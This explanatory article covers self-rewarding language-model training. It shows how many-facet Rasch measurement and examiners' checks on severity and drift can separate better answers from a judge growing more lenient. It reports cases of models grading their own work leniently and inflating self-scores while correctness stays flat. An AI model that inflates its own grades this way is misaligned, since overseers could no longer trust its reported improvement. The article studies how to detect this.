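# Measuring severity and drift in language-model judges during self-rewarding training

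## Self-rewarding training and the meaning of a rising score

Self-rewarding training improves a language model using its own grades. The model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them, a training step makes answers like the high-graded ones more likely, and the updated model repeats the cycle. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method to get around a shortage of human judgment. Developers usually teach a model what people want by collecting human preferences between answers. Often they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then freeze it and use it to score the first model's answers. The human data limits how good the reward model can get, and a frozen reward model cannot improve while the other model does. Yuan and colleagues therefore used one model to both write and grade answers, so that the grader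 would keep learning too.

Self-rewarding training makes the grades hard to interpret. When the average grade rises from one round to the next, the answers may have improved, but the grader has also changed.

The model is the actor when it writes answers and the judge when it grades them. A checkpoint is the model at the end of one training iteration.

### The judge and its rubric

A language-model judge is a language model with a grading prompt, which usually contains a rubric (a written list of what earns credit). The judge reads an instruction and one or more candidate answers, writes out some reasoning and ends with a verdict. *JudgePanel* (2026) defines it the same way. The verdict can be a pass or fail, a choice between two answers, or a number.

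Under Yuan and colleagues' rubric, the judge awards an answer up to five points, one for each criterion the answer meets. The first point is for being relevant and giving some information, even if it is incomplete. The second is for addressing a substantial part of the question, the third for answering its basic elements in a useful way, and the fourth for being direct, comprehensive and well organized. The fifth is for showing expert knowledge and containing nothing superfluous. The judge justifies its total in up to 100 words and then states it. The prompt does not specify how much of the question counts as "substantial" or how helpful an answer must be to count as "useful". Those thresholds depend on the judge's weights, so training can change them even when the rubric's wording stays the same.

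Yuan and colleagues also trained their model to grade answers before the loop began. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The grading examples came from a dataset in which people had ranked several answers to the same prompt. An early version of the model graded those answers, and the researchers kept a grading only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.

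So the human data checked the order of the grades and left their level alone. A judge that gave every answer one point more would have passed the same filter, at least until it ran into the top of the scale. (The researchers did notice that a great many answers were getting a 4, and they threw out some of those examples to even out the distribution.)

### One iteration, step by step

With a first checkpoint in hand, an iteration in the main experiments of Yuan and colleagues went like this:

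1. A separate model, which stayed the same throughout, wrote new prompts in imitation of eight examples.
2. The current checkpoint, as actor, wrote four answers to each prompt. It sampled its words with some randomness, so the four differed.
3. The same checkpoint, as judge, graded each answer three times, because its grades varied from one attempt to the next. The average of the three became the answer's grade.
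4. For each prompt, the highest-graded answer became the preferred one and the lowest-graded answer the rejected one. If the two grades were equal, the researchers discarded the pair.
5. Training on these pairs produced the next checkpoint, which took over both roles.

Suppose answer A gets scores of 4, 4 and 5, B gets 3, 4 and 3, C gets 4, 4 and 4, and D gets 3, 2 and 3. The averages are 4.33, 3.33, 4.00 and 2.67. A and D form the pair, and B and C are not used.

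The training in step 5 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains, works on preference pairs directly and needs no separate reward model: it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a fixed reference model. In the notation of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the loss for a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ is

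$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those under the reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference.

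The grades, 4.33 and 2.67, determine only which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, and they do not appear in this formula.

Yuan and colleagues ran the loop twice. The first checkpoint's grades yielded 3,964 pairs, which trained the second checkpoint, and the second checkpoint's grades yielded 6,942 pairs, which trained a third. Other versions of the method vary the number of answers, the form of the grade and the training algorithm. All versions use a single set of parameters to generate both the answers and the rewards, so an update to one changes the other, according to the general description in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). According to Zhu and colleagues, the same recipe can improve a model in some settings and make it sharply worse in others.

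### Three ways for the average to rise

Suppose the average grade that the model gives its own answers goes from 3.4 at one checkpoint to 3.9 at the next (again invented numbers). The actor may be writing better answers, the judge may have become more lenient, or the prompts may have become easier to answer well. As a rough sum,

change in average grade = gain in answer quality + gain in leniency + drop in difficulty.

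A rise of 0.5 could be all quality. It could also be −0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1, in which case the answers got worse.

The method is meant to produce better answers, and Yuan and colleagues reported that their model improved over its iterations both at following instructions and at judging. Better judging helps the training but makes the grades harder to interpret, because a better judge may give a different average grade. It might notice mistakes that its predecessor missed, so the average could fall even as the answers improved.

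Direct evidence shows that models can grade their own work leniently. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out long tasks in a simulated set of apps, with a stronger outside model as judge. They then had the model in training grade the same attempts against the same criteria. The two judges agreed on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts. When they disagreed, the model in training was almost always the more lenient judge. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that the outside judge had failed, and failed only 1.3% of those the outside judge had passed. This comparison covers only one point in time, so it shows that the model was more lenient than the outside judge but not whether that leniency grows.

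*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a run in which a model's pass rate for its own answers to school mathematics problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. A change in the judge does not fully explain the increase, because a frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the later wrong answers.

Easier prompts are the least discussed of the three causes. The risk was limited in Yuan and colleagues' main experiments because the model that wrote the prompts never changed. But two of the eight examples it imitated came from model-generated data, and in a further experiment the researchers had the newly trained model write its own prompts. A model that writes the prompts, answers them and grades the answers can raise its average score by drifting towards prompts it already handles well, even if it gets no better at answering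 any given prompt.

The criteria can also become easier or harder. Gandhi and colleagues had their outside judge write new criteria for each task during training, aimed at the model's likely mistakes, and the model passed 74.2% of them on average. When they scored the model's attempts against a fixed list of criteria instead, the pass rate was 91.3%, a 17-point gap that came from the criteria.

### What examiners call severity and drift

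People who run exams with written or spoken answers have dealt with this problem for decades, because their graders also differ from one another and change over time. Severity is a grader's tendency to give lower scores than other graders to answers of the same quality, and leniency is the opposite. Both are defined only relative to other graders or to agreed benchmark scores.

Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) gives a clear example from a test of German as a foreign language. Two examiners, Rater 13 and Rater 03, independently placed the same 21 essays on a four-level scale. They chose the same level for only five. Rater 03 placed the other 16 higher, ten by one level and six by two, so the average difference across all 21 essays was about one level. Yet the examiners broadly agreed about which essays were better than which (the correlation between their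 scores was 0.66). They had different ideas of what each level required, so a candidate's result depended on who marked the essay.

That unfairness is one reason to monitor examiners. Another is that public exams produce far too many scripts for one person to mark. Ofqual (2025), the national exam regulator, counted more than 17 million scripts and around 73,000 examiner contracts for England's main school exams. One common check is seeding, which Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes. Senior examiners agree on a mark for certain answers in advance, and the exam board slips these answers into an examiner's pile, typically at a rate of about 5%. The examiner marks them without knowing which they are, and the board compares the examiner's marks with the agreed ones.

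Seeding compares an examiner with a standard. Testing bodies also have to compare scoring between years to check for drift, a change over time in how a grader scores answers of the same quality. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, describe the usual case, in which a testing body reuses a question and must check that the new raters have not moved away from the original scoring. If they have, the difference in scores between the two groups of candidates is partly due to the graders. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that drift can bias estimates of change between occasions, and that in extreme cases the testing body may have to drop the question. The standard precaution is to have the later graders rescore a selection of the earlier answers. Donoghue and Sgammato add that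 the same issue arises when a revised version of an automated scoring engine replaces the old one, which is quite close to what happens at every iteration of self-rewarding training.

Drift among human graders can go in either direction and can be small. In Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable across administrations, scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe, and essay scoring became more severe or more lenient depending on the trait. The estimated effect on a student's final scaled score was less than one point. These results are reassuring about a well-run program with trained graders, but they are weak evidence about a language-model judge, because self-rewarding training uses the judge's grades to change the same weights that produce them.

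An average score can also fail to reveal two other faults, halo and centrality. Halo is a grader's tendency to let one overall impression influence its scores on every criterion. For example, an answer that deserves 5 for clarity and 2 for accuracy might get 4 for both because it reads well. Centrality is overuse of the middle of the scale. If four answers deserve 1, 2, 4 and 5, a severe grader might give them 0, 1, 3 and 4, which lowers the average from 3 to 2. A grader with strong centrality might give them 2, 3, 3 and 4, which keeps the average at 3 but makes the scores much less useful for telling which answers are good. In the self-rewarding loop, centrality would also produce more pairs with equal or almost equal grades, where chance variation in the grading can decide which answer the training favours.

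### Self-grading in 2026

Developers still use self-rewarding training, often with reinforcement learning in place of DPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes using it for tasks that simple rules or test cases cannot check. The actor network also serves as the judge, and the developers train it to answer and judge at the same time. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains one model both to write research reports and to evaluate them. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about sound compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs, and its reward combines the results with a check of the final answer. *Grad2Reward* (2026) applies self-judging to open-ended questions, including medical and scientific ones, and reports results close to those obtained with much larger judges.

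Lower cost is a large part of the appeal of self-rewarding training. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced their outside judge with the model in training, the cost of grading 100 training steps fell from $1,607 to $316. To guard against leniency, they had the model grade three times and counted a criterion as passed only if it passed all three times.

Other designs keep the judge from drifting with the actor. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for its own subtasks, but tests those rubrics against verified outcomes because shared weights could otherwise inflate the scores without improving quality. One of the comparison methods in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as judge. This prevents drift, but it also prevents the judge from improving, which was the reason for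 letting the model grade itself.

When people grade answers, language testers can use the many-facet Rasch model to estimate separately how each rating depends on the quality of the answer, the difficulty of the criterion, the severity of the judge and how hard it is to reach each step of the rating scale. No published study appears to have fitted this model across the iterations of a self-rewarding run. Can researchers use it, together with the checks that testing bodies use on their examiners, to distinguish better answers from more lenient grading when the grader also wrote the answers and changes with every round of training?

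## The many-facet Rasch model and its assumptions

The many-facet Rasch model gives the odds that a judge awards one score rather than the score just below it, based on answer quality, criterion difficulty, judge severity and the steps of the rating scale. With enough ratings, a researcher can estimate all four together and then calculate the score each answer would have received from a judge of average severity.

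Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for test questions scored right or wrong. It has two facets, the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and the logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty. In 1989, John Michael Linacre extended the model to include further facets, such as the rater; Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* summarizes this extension. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) explain its purpose with a diving competition in which divers perform different dives before judges who differ in severity. The aim is to find the most skilful diver regardless of which dives and judges each diver had. In self-rewarding training, the answers correspond to the divers and the checkpoints to the judges.

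### The equation

Suppose judge $j$ grades answer $n$ on criterion $i$. The model is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the criterion, $\alpha_j$ the severity of the judge and $\tau_k$ the threshold for score $k$. The left side is a log odds, so every term on the right is in logits. One extra logit of quality and one logit less of severity have the same effect: each multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.

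In this model, quality means whatever raises an answer's scores across judges and criteria. The equation does not tie it to an outside standard such as correctness. A criterion is difficult if answers tend to score low on it, whichever judge grades them. If the judge gives a single overall grade, as in Yuan and colleagues' five-point rubric, there is only one criterion, and the researcher can set its difficulty to zero.

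A threshold is the point on the logit scale where two neighbouring scores are equally likely, for a judge of severity 0 and a criterion of difficulty 0. A scale from 1 to 5 has four thresholds. They can be unevenly spaced, which is useful because a rubric might make the fifth point much harder to earn than the second. Averaging raw grades treats every step as the same size, but Niu, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that data from rubrics rarely support this assumption.

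In the simplest version, all judges share one set of thresholds, so they differ only in how far they shift the whole scale up or down. Linacre and colleagues also describe versions in which each judge, or each pair of judge and criterion, has its own thresholds.

### A worked example

As an example, a judge of severity 0 scores an answer of quality 1 on a criterion of difficulty 0, using a 1–5 scale with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The log odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0 − 0 − (−1.5) = 2.5, so a 2 is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.2, times as likely as a 1. Similarly, a 3 is 4.5 times as likely as a 2, a 4 is 1.6 times as likely as a 3, and a 5 is 0.6 times as likely as a 4. If a score of 1 has a weight of 1, the five scores have weights of 1, 12.2, 54.6, 90.0 and 54.6. Dividing each weight by their sum, 212.4, gives the probabilities in the first row below. The other rows repeat the calculation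 for two judges who are more lenient.

| Severity | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.87 |
| −1 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 4.48 |
| −2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 80.5% | 4.79 |

The first logit of leniency adds 0.61 to the expected score, the second adds 0.31, and a third would add 0.13. These steps are equal in logits, but they raise the raw score by less and less as it approaches its maximum of 5.

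A self-rewarding run whose average grade went from 3.87 to 4.48 to 4.79 would appear to be levelling off, even though it moved equally far on the logit scale in both iterations. The ceiling also distorts comparisons between judges. Two judges one logit apart differ by 0.61 points on this answer, but by only 0.13 on an answer of quality 3. A researcher who compared them only on excellent answers would wrongly conclude that they were almost equally lenient.

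### From grades to estimates

The researcher has to estimate everything on the right of the equation from the grades alone. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed grades most probable. For this model, those values make each judge's expected total equal the total the judge actually gave, as Winsteps describes. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, all known to have quality 1 on the scale above, and the grades add up to 448. The estimated severity is −1, because a judge of severity −1 has an expected score of 4.48 on each answer. In a real analysis the qualities are unknown too, so the software adjusts the estimates for answers, criteria and judges until all of their expected totals match the actual ones.

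If every judge gives an answer a 5, the model has no finite estimate of the answer's quality, because the expected score approaches 5 but never reaches it. The same is true of the severity of a judge who gives every answer a 5. Analysts have to drop these cases or treat them specially, which is inconvenient with language-model judges that often give top marks.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The equation contains only differences, so adding one logit to the quality of every answer and to the severity of every judge changes no probability. In the example, an answer of quality 2 scored by a judge of severity 0 also has an expected score of 4.48. Eckes, in the chapter for the Council of Europe, fixes the zero point in the usual way, by setting the average severity, the average criterion difficulty and the sum of the thresholds to zero and leaving the qualities unconstrained.

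A severity estimate is therefore relative to the other judges in the analysis. If all of them became one logit more lenient, their estimated severities would stay the same and the answers would appear to have improved by one logit. Detecting this shift requires a fixed reference, such as having every checkpoint grade the same anchor answers.

Each estimate has a standard error, which shrinks with more ratings. If the other values are known, the standard error of a judge's severity is one divided by the square root of the sum of the ratings' variances. In the worked example, a rating by the judge of severity 0 has a variance of 0.77, so 100 ratings give a standard error of 0.11 logits and 400 give 0.06. For the judge of severity −2, the variance is only 0.20, so 100 ratings give a standard error of 0.22 logits. Grades near the ceiling carry less information, so severity is harder to measure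 when a judge is very lenient.

In Eckes's analysis of the German writing test, the 18 raters ranged from +2.40 to −2.24 logits in severity, a spread about a third as wide as that of the candidates' proficiency. Raters 13 and 03, the two examiners who placed the same 21 essays about one level apart, had severities of +2.09 and −2.01. Eckes also converts each severity into a "fair average", the score that the rater would be expected to give the average candidate. It was 3.08 for Rater 13 and 4.17 for Rater 03, again about one level apart.

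Two other raters in the same data offer a closer parallel to self-grading. Rater 14 and Rater 10 gave similar average scores, 3.45 and 3.48, although Rater 10 was far more lenient, with a severity of −1.02 compared with Rater 14's +1.83. Rater 10 had marked weaker candidates, which almost cancelled out the effect of the leniency. The fair averages were 3.15 for Rater 14 and 3.94 for Rater 10.

Linacre and colleagues found a similar reversal among 287 candidates for a laboratory qualification. After adjustment for severity, one candidate with 25 points came out level with another who had 33, because the first had drawn severe judges and the second lenient ones. This case was extreme, and across all candidates, raw totals and severity-adjusted measures ranked people in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.976). Such close agreement is expected when judges are well trained and rotate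 among the candidates, but self-rewarding training has no such rotation.

### Erratic and muted judges

A severity estimate is of little use if the judge grades haphazardly. To check for this, the analyst compares each observed score $x$ with the expected score $e$ and with $w$, the variance of the score under the model. Two summaries over a judge's $N$ ratings are standard:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{(x-e)^2}{w}, \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-e)^2}{\sum w}.$$

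Both have an expected value of 1. Values above 1 mean the scores are more erratic than the model predicts, and values below 1 mean they are too predictable.

Outfit is more sensitive to a single very unexpected grade, and infit to a pattern of smaller misses. Suppose a judge of severity 0 grades ten answers. Nine have an expected score of 3.87, and the judge's scores on them vary exactly as much as the model predicts. The tenth has an expected score of 4.79 but gets a 3. Its squared standardized residual is 16.1, so the outfit is (9 + 16.1)/10 = 2.5. The infit is only 1.4, because infit weights each answer by its score variance, which is small near the top of the scale.

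Linacre's rule of thumb in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?* is that values from 0.5 to 1.5 are productive for measurement. Many analysts prefer 0.7 to 1.3. Under the 0.5 to 1.5 rule, the judge in this example passes on infit but fails on outfit, so the sensible next step is to read the tenth answer.

Low values deserve as much suspicion as high ones. Linacre, in *Diagnosing Misfit*, calls such ratings "muted" and lists overuse of the middle categories and collusion among the possible causes. Eckes adds halo, and gives the example of two insecure raters who confer to be on the safe side. Linacre also notes that values below 0.5 can make the measurement look more reliable than it is. Language-model judges that make the same mistakes could produce low values without conferring.

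Neither statistic detects a uniform shift in leniency, because the severity term absorbs it. A judge could therefore become two logits more lenient between checkpoints and still have an infit of 1.0.

### Language models on the severity scale

Researchers have begun to fit the model to language models' ratings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech, using a ten-item questionnaire that its designers had built on Rasch principles and calibrated with more than 11,000 human annotators. The items range from negative sentiment through insult and dehumanization to calls for genocide. The scale measures hatefulness instead of quality, so a less severe rater, who gives higher scores, is quicker to see hate.

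In one analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values from the human data and estimated only the language models' severities and thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median human. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful response on the same comment and item are about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52). This compares different models rather than stages of one model's training, but it gives some reason to expect a judge's severity to change as its abilities improve.

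Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine language models became significantly more severe, by 0.27 to 0.61 logits. A severity estimate therefore describes a language model together with its grading prompt, so researchers comparing checkpoints have to keep the prompt the same.

A separate analysis estimated the scale from the nine language models' ratings alone, without fixing any values from the human scale. The resulting scores put 5,990 comments in much the same order as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The two scales differed at the extreme end, where a comment had to be more severe for the language models to rate it as dehumanizing, violent or genocidal than for human raters to do so.

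The thresholds showed a problem that the rank correlation does not show. On a five-step item, the threshold for "strongly agree" should be higher than that for "agree". On the items about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the language models' thresholds followed no overall order. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the category between them is not the most likely response to any comment. Yet the models agreed well on the violence item (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement). They may have agreed mostly on the clear cases and used the responses in between without much order.

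Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, describe considerable disagreement over whether disordered thresholds mean that the model fits badly. *Rating Scales, Disordering and Inferential Falsification* quotes the psychometrician David Andrich as saying that nothing forces the estimates into order. Human raters had trouble with the same questionnaire, and its designers had already cut the genocide item from five responses to two. Disordered thresholds are best treated as a reason to look at how a judge uses each score. For instance, if a self-rewarding judge hardly ever gives a 3, a move from 2 to 4 is in practice one step.

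*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) reports how ten language models and two certified human raters scored 120 pieces of writing in Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. Thirty American college students wrote four pieces each. Newer systems have since replaced all ten models, so the results are a weak guide to current judges, but they show what the output of such an analysis looks like. The table gives the severities of seven of the twelve raters when scoring overall quality, each with a standard error of 0.11.

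| Rater | Severity | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human R2 | −0.81 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Human R1 | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.14 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.29 |

Gemini 2.0 was 1.62 logits more severe than ChatGPT 3.5, and its average score was about 1.1 points lower. Jiao and colleagues note that the severities average zero across the panel, so a different set of raters could change them. ChatGPT 4's severity of 0.02 means it was close to the average of these twelve raters, but doesn't show that its scores were right.

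Jiao and colleagues take the low fit values for the two humans as a possible sign of centrality, but these values could also mean that the humans were more consistent than the other raters. The thresholds and the spread of the logit scale reflect the consistency of the whole panel, so two steady raters among ten noisier ones will look "too predictable". R2's scores were also among the most consistent across the four writing tasks, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits centrality.

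Conversely, a language model can pass a fit test without being a good judge. Gemini 2.0's infit and outfit were inside the strict limits of 0.7 and 1.3, yet its scores were the least consistent of all across the four tasks, with a Cronbach's alpha (a consistency index normally between 0 and 1) of 0.35, compared with 0.81 for R2. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) warn against using the results to rank language models because the sample is so small.

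A good fit across a whole panel can mislead in the same way. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to grades that 17 small open-weight language models gave 1,600 machine-written news summaries on four criteria, and separately to eight human raters' grades of the same summaries. The fit was good by the usual measures. The reliability of the quality estimates, meaning the share of their spread that is not measurement error, was 0.95 for the language models and 0.86 for the humans. But the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37, so what the language models measured precisely overlapped only in part with what the humans measured.

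The choice of raters explains some of this. When Cong and colleagues compared only the seven largest language models with the three expert humans, the rank correlation rose to 0.69. The leftover errors still differed between the two groups. Relative to humans, the language models' scores were most unstable on factual consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, while the humans' were most unstable on coherence.

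### Five assumptions

The estimates mean what they appear to mean only under certain conditions. Five of them matter most when a language model grades itself.

1. Ratings link the judges. A researcher can compare two judges only if some chain of shared answers or shared criteria connects them. Linacre and colleagues give the example of an exam in which one judge marks every performance on the first task and another marks every performance on the second. If scores are lower on the second task, no analysis can tell whether the task was harder or the judge more severe. Linking does not require everyone to mark everything, though. In their laboratory exam only one judge rated each performance, but each candidate met three judges in changing combinations, and that was enough. Self-rewarding training by default has no links at all, because each checkpoint grades only its own new answers. The cost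 of a missing link can be large. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for AI models with five calibrated judges, the gap between the most lenient judge and the most severe is 1.10 logits, or roughly a third of the whole spread in the models' ability. A new judge whose leniency nobody has estimated cannot be placed on the benchmark's scale, and every new checkpoint is a judge of that kind.

2. One number describes a judge's severity. The basic equation allows a judge to be stricter or more lenient overall, but not strict about accuracy and lenient about style. Real judges are less tidy. In the essay study, DeepSeek V3 was on the lenient side of the panel for completing the task (−0.30) and on the severe side for language use (+0.54). Sachdeva and Boudol added a correction for each pairing of language model and questionnaire item, and 30 of the 90 corrections were statistically significant. Severity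 can also vary along the rating scale. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a conference paper from 2026, reports that judges who are severe only at certain score boundaries can change who passes and who fails. How much this matters depends on the purpose. When Linacre and colleagues gave each of their 15 judges personal thresholds, the order of the candidates hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the spread of the judges' severities roughly doubled. For someone who only wants to rank the answers, the simple version would have been fine. A researcher looking for drift wants the severities themselves, and those depended heavily on the choice.

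3. Judges do not favour particular authors. The equation has a term for the judge and a term for the answer, but none for the combination of a judge and the author of the answer. Analysts can add one. Sachdeva and Boudol did something similar for the group that a comment attacked, and found that 82 of 126 combinations of language model and group departed significantly from the model's overall severity. All nine models, for example, were quicker to see hate in comments about Muslims. In self-rewarding training the combination that matters is a checkpoint grading its own work. If it gives itself extra credit and no other judge sees the same answers, the extra credit counts as quality.

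4. Errors are independent once the model has accounted for quality, difficulty and severity. If one judge scores an answer unexpectedly high, that should give no hint of how the next judge will score it. Winsteps puts this as treating each rater as an independent expert and not as a "scoring machine". Successive checkpoints of one language model are poor candidates for independent experts, because each starts from the weights of the one before. Repeated grading by the same checkpoint is weaker evidence still. Yuan and colleagues' judge graded every answer three times. In the worked example, 300 independent ratings would give a standard error of 0.07, but if the three grades for each answer were always identical, the true figure would be the 0.11 that belongs to 100 ratings. Independence can fail in human studies too. In Jiao and colleagues' essay study, one of the two human raters had supplied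 the scoring examples and guidance for all ten language models.

5. Quality keeps its meaning as the answers change. The model places every answer on a single line, so a higher position has to mean more of the same thing at the end of training as at the beginning. Suppose the early answers differ mainly in whether they are correct, and the later ones mainly in how confident and polished they sound. If the judges reward both, the analysis will put all of the answers on one line, and the fit statistics may raise no alarm because the judges still agree. The run that Zhou reported, in which the pass rate climbed and the share of correct answers did not, is a likely case. Because the frozen copy of the original judge also became easier to convince, an analysis that used it as the fixed point would probably have recorded part of the climb as a gain in quality.

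## Why self-assigned scores alone cannot reveal drift

In self-rewarding training, each checkpoint grades only its own answers, so the many-facet Rasch model cannot compare one checkpoint with the next. Any amount of drift, in either direction, fits the self-assigned scores equally well.

### The proof

When checkpoint $t$ grades its own answer $n$ on criterion $i$, the right side of the model's equation is $\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_t - \tau_k$. Choose any number $c_t$. Add it to the quality of every answer that checkpoint $t$ wrote, and also to checkpoint $t$'s severity. The right side becomes

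$$(\theta_n + c_t) - \delta_i - (\alpha_t + c_t) - \tau_k = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_t - \tau_k,$$

so every score is exactly as probable as before, and all values of $c_t$ tie under maximum likelihood.

If the two judges shared even one answer, the two constants would have to be equal. If judge 2 also graded an answer by checkpoint 1, adding $c_1$ to that answer's quality would raise its odds of a high score from judge 2, unless judge 2's severity also rose by $c_1$.

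When five checkpoints grade only themselves, there are five separate undetermined constants. Fixing the zero point of the scale removes one and leaves four, one for each step between consecutive checkpoints. The scores therefore place no constraint on the drift at any step.

Using the same rubric throughout does not reveal drift, because $c_t$ cancels whatever the values of $\delta_i$ and $\tau_k$. Collecting more self-grades does not reveal it either. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about leaderboards that rely on language-model judges, where more comparisons under the same protocol narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate without removing the bias.

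The term $c_t$ shifts all of a checkpoint's scores equally, so it does not affect comparisons between answers scored by that checkpoint. DPO needs only these comparisons, so the training loop runs without any link between the scores of different checkpoints. Such a link is needed only to tell whether the model has improved.

### Disconnected subsets

Language testers call groups of ratings disconnected subsets when no chain of shared answers or criteria links them. Winsteps' *Subsets.txt* gives an example in which pairs of judges rate separate groups of people. Betty gets the highest score, but she may have been the most able or she may have had lenient judges. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that all the values in one subset can shift together, relative to another subset, without changing the fit. The constant $c_t$ is the same kind of shift, with each checkpoint as its own subset.

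A few essays graded by more than one examiner can be enough to compare examiners' severity. In the German writing test that Eckes analysed for the Council of Europe, one of the 18 examiners, Rater 06, also graded two essays from each of the other 17 examiners' piles. Without those extra grades, the others would have split into three groups with no essays in common. Raters 14 and 10 had similar average scores but differed greatly in severity. They would have been in different groups, and nobody could have discovered the difference.

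A disconnected analysis can look sound because, according to Winsteps, missing links don't affect standard errors or fit statistics, and the output still lists a severity for every judge. Those severities are only one of infinitely many solutions, so a researcher has to check the links separately.

According to *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, analysts of human exams can only add an assumption after the ratings are collected. They might assume that all judges are equally severe, which Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes* points out is already assumed by anyone who takes raw scores at face value. Or they might assume that the groups of candidates are equally able on average, which is called group anchoring. In a self-rewarding run, analysts who assume equal severity must attribute the whole rise in self-scores to better answers, while those who use group anchoring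 must attribute it all to leniency.

Group anchoring has trouble estimating rater severity even in ordinary exams. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested it in simulations and on 13 raters' scores for 75 high-school musical performances. Group anchoring estimated the students' ability about as well as partly linked designs did, but its estimates for the raters were less stable. Self-rewarding training is a harder case because it is meant to make later answers better than earlier ones.

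A saved checkpoint grades as it did during the run, apart from randomness in sampling, whereas a human examiner cannot return to last year's standards. If researchers kept the weights and the answers, they can collect the missing grades after training.

### Two checkpoints, four averages

Suppose all of a checkpoint's answers have the same quality and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. The predicted grades then depend only on quality minus severity, which can serve as a score in logits. This score is 0 when the old checkpoint grades its own answers and 1.3 when the new checkpoint grades its own. With the thresholds from the earlier worked example, the average grade on the five-point scale rises from 3.00 to 4.09.

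Set the old judge's severity to 0, which makes the quality of the old answers 0 as well. For the new checkpoint, quality minus severity must be 1.3, and all of these fit:

- quality 1.3 and severity 0, so the answers improved and the judge stayed the same;
- quality 0.5 and severity −0.8, so most of the rise is leniency;
- quality −0.4 and severity −1.7, so the answers got worse.

To find out which is true, have each checkpoint grade the other's answers. If the rise were all quality, the new judge would score the old answers 0, as the old judge did, and the old judge would score the new answers 1.3. Suppose the results are these instead, with the average grade in brackets:

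| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0 (3.00) | 0.5 (3.46) |
| New judge | 0.8 (3.71) | 1.3 (4.09) |

The old answers have not changed, so their 0.8-point gain under the new judge comes from its greater leniency. The new answers score 0.5 points higher than the old ones under the old judge because they are better, since that judge has not changed.

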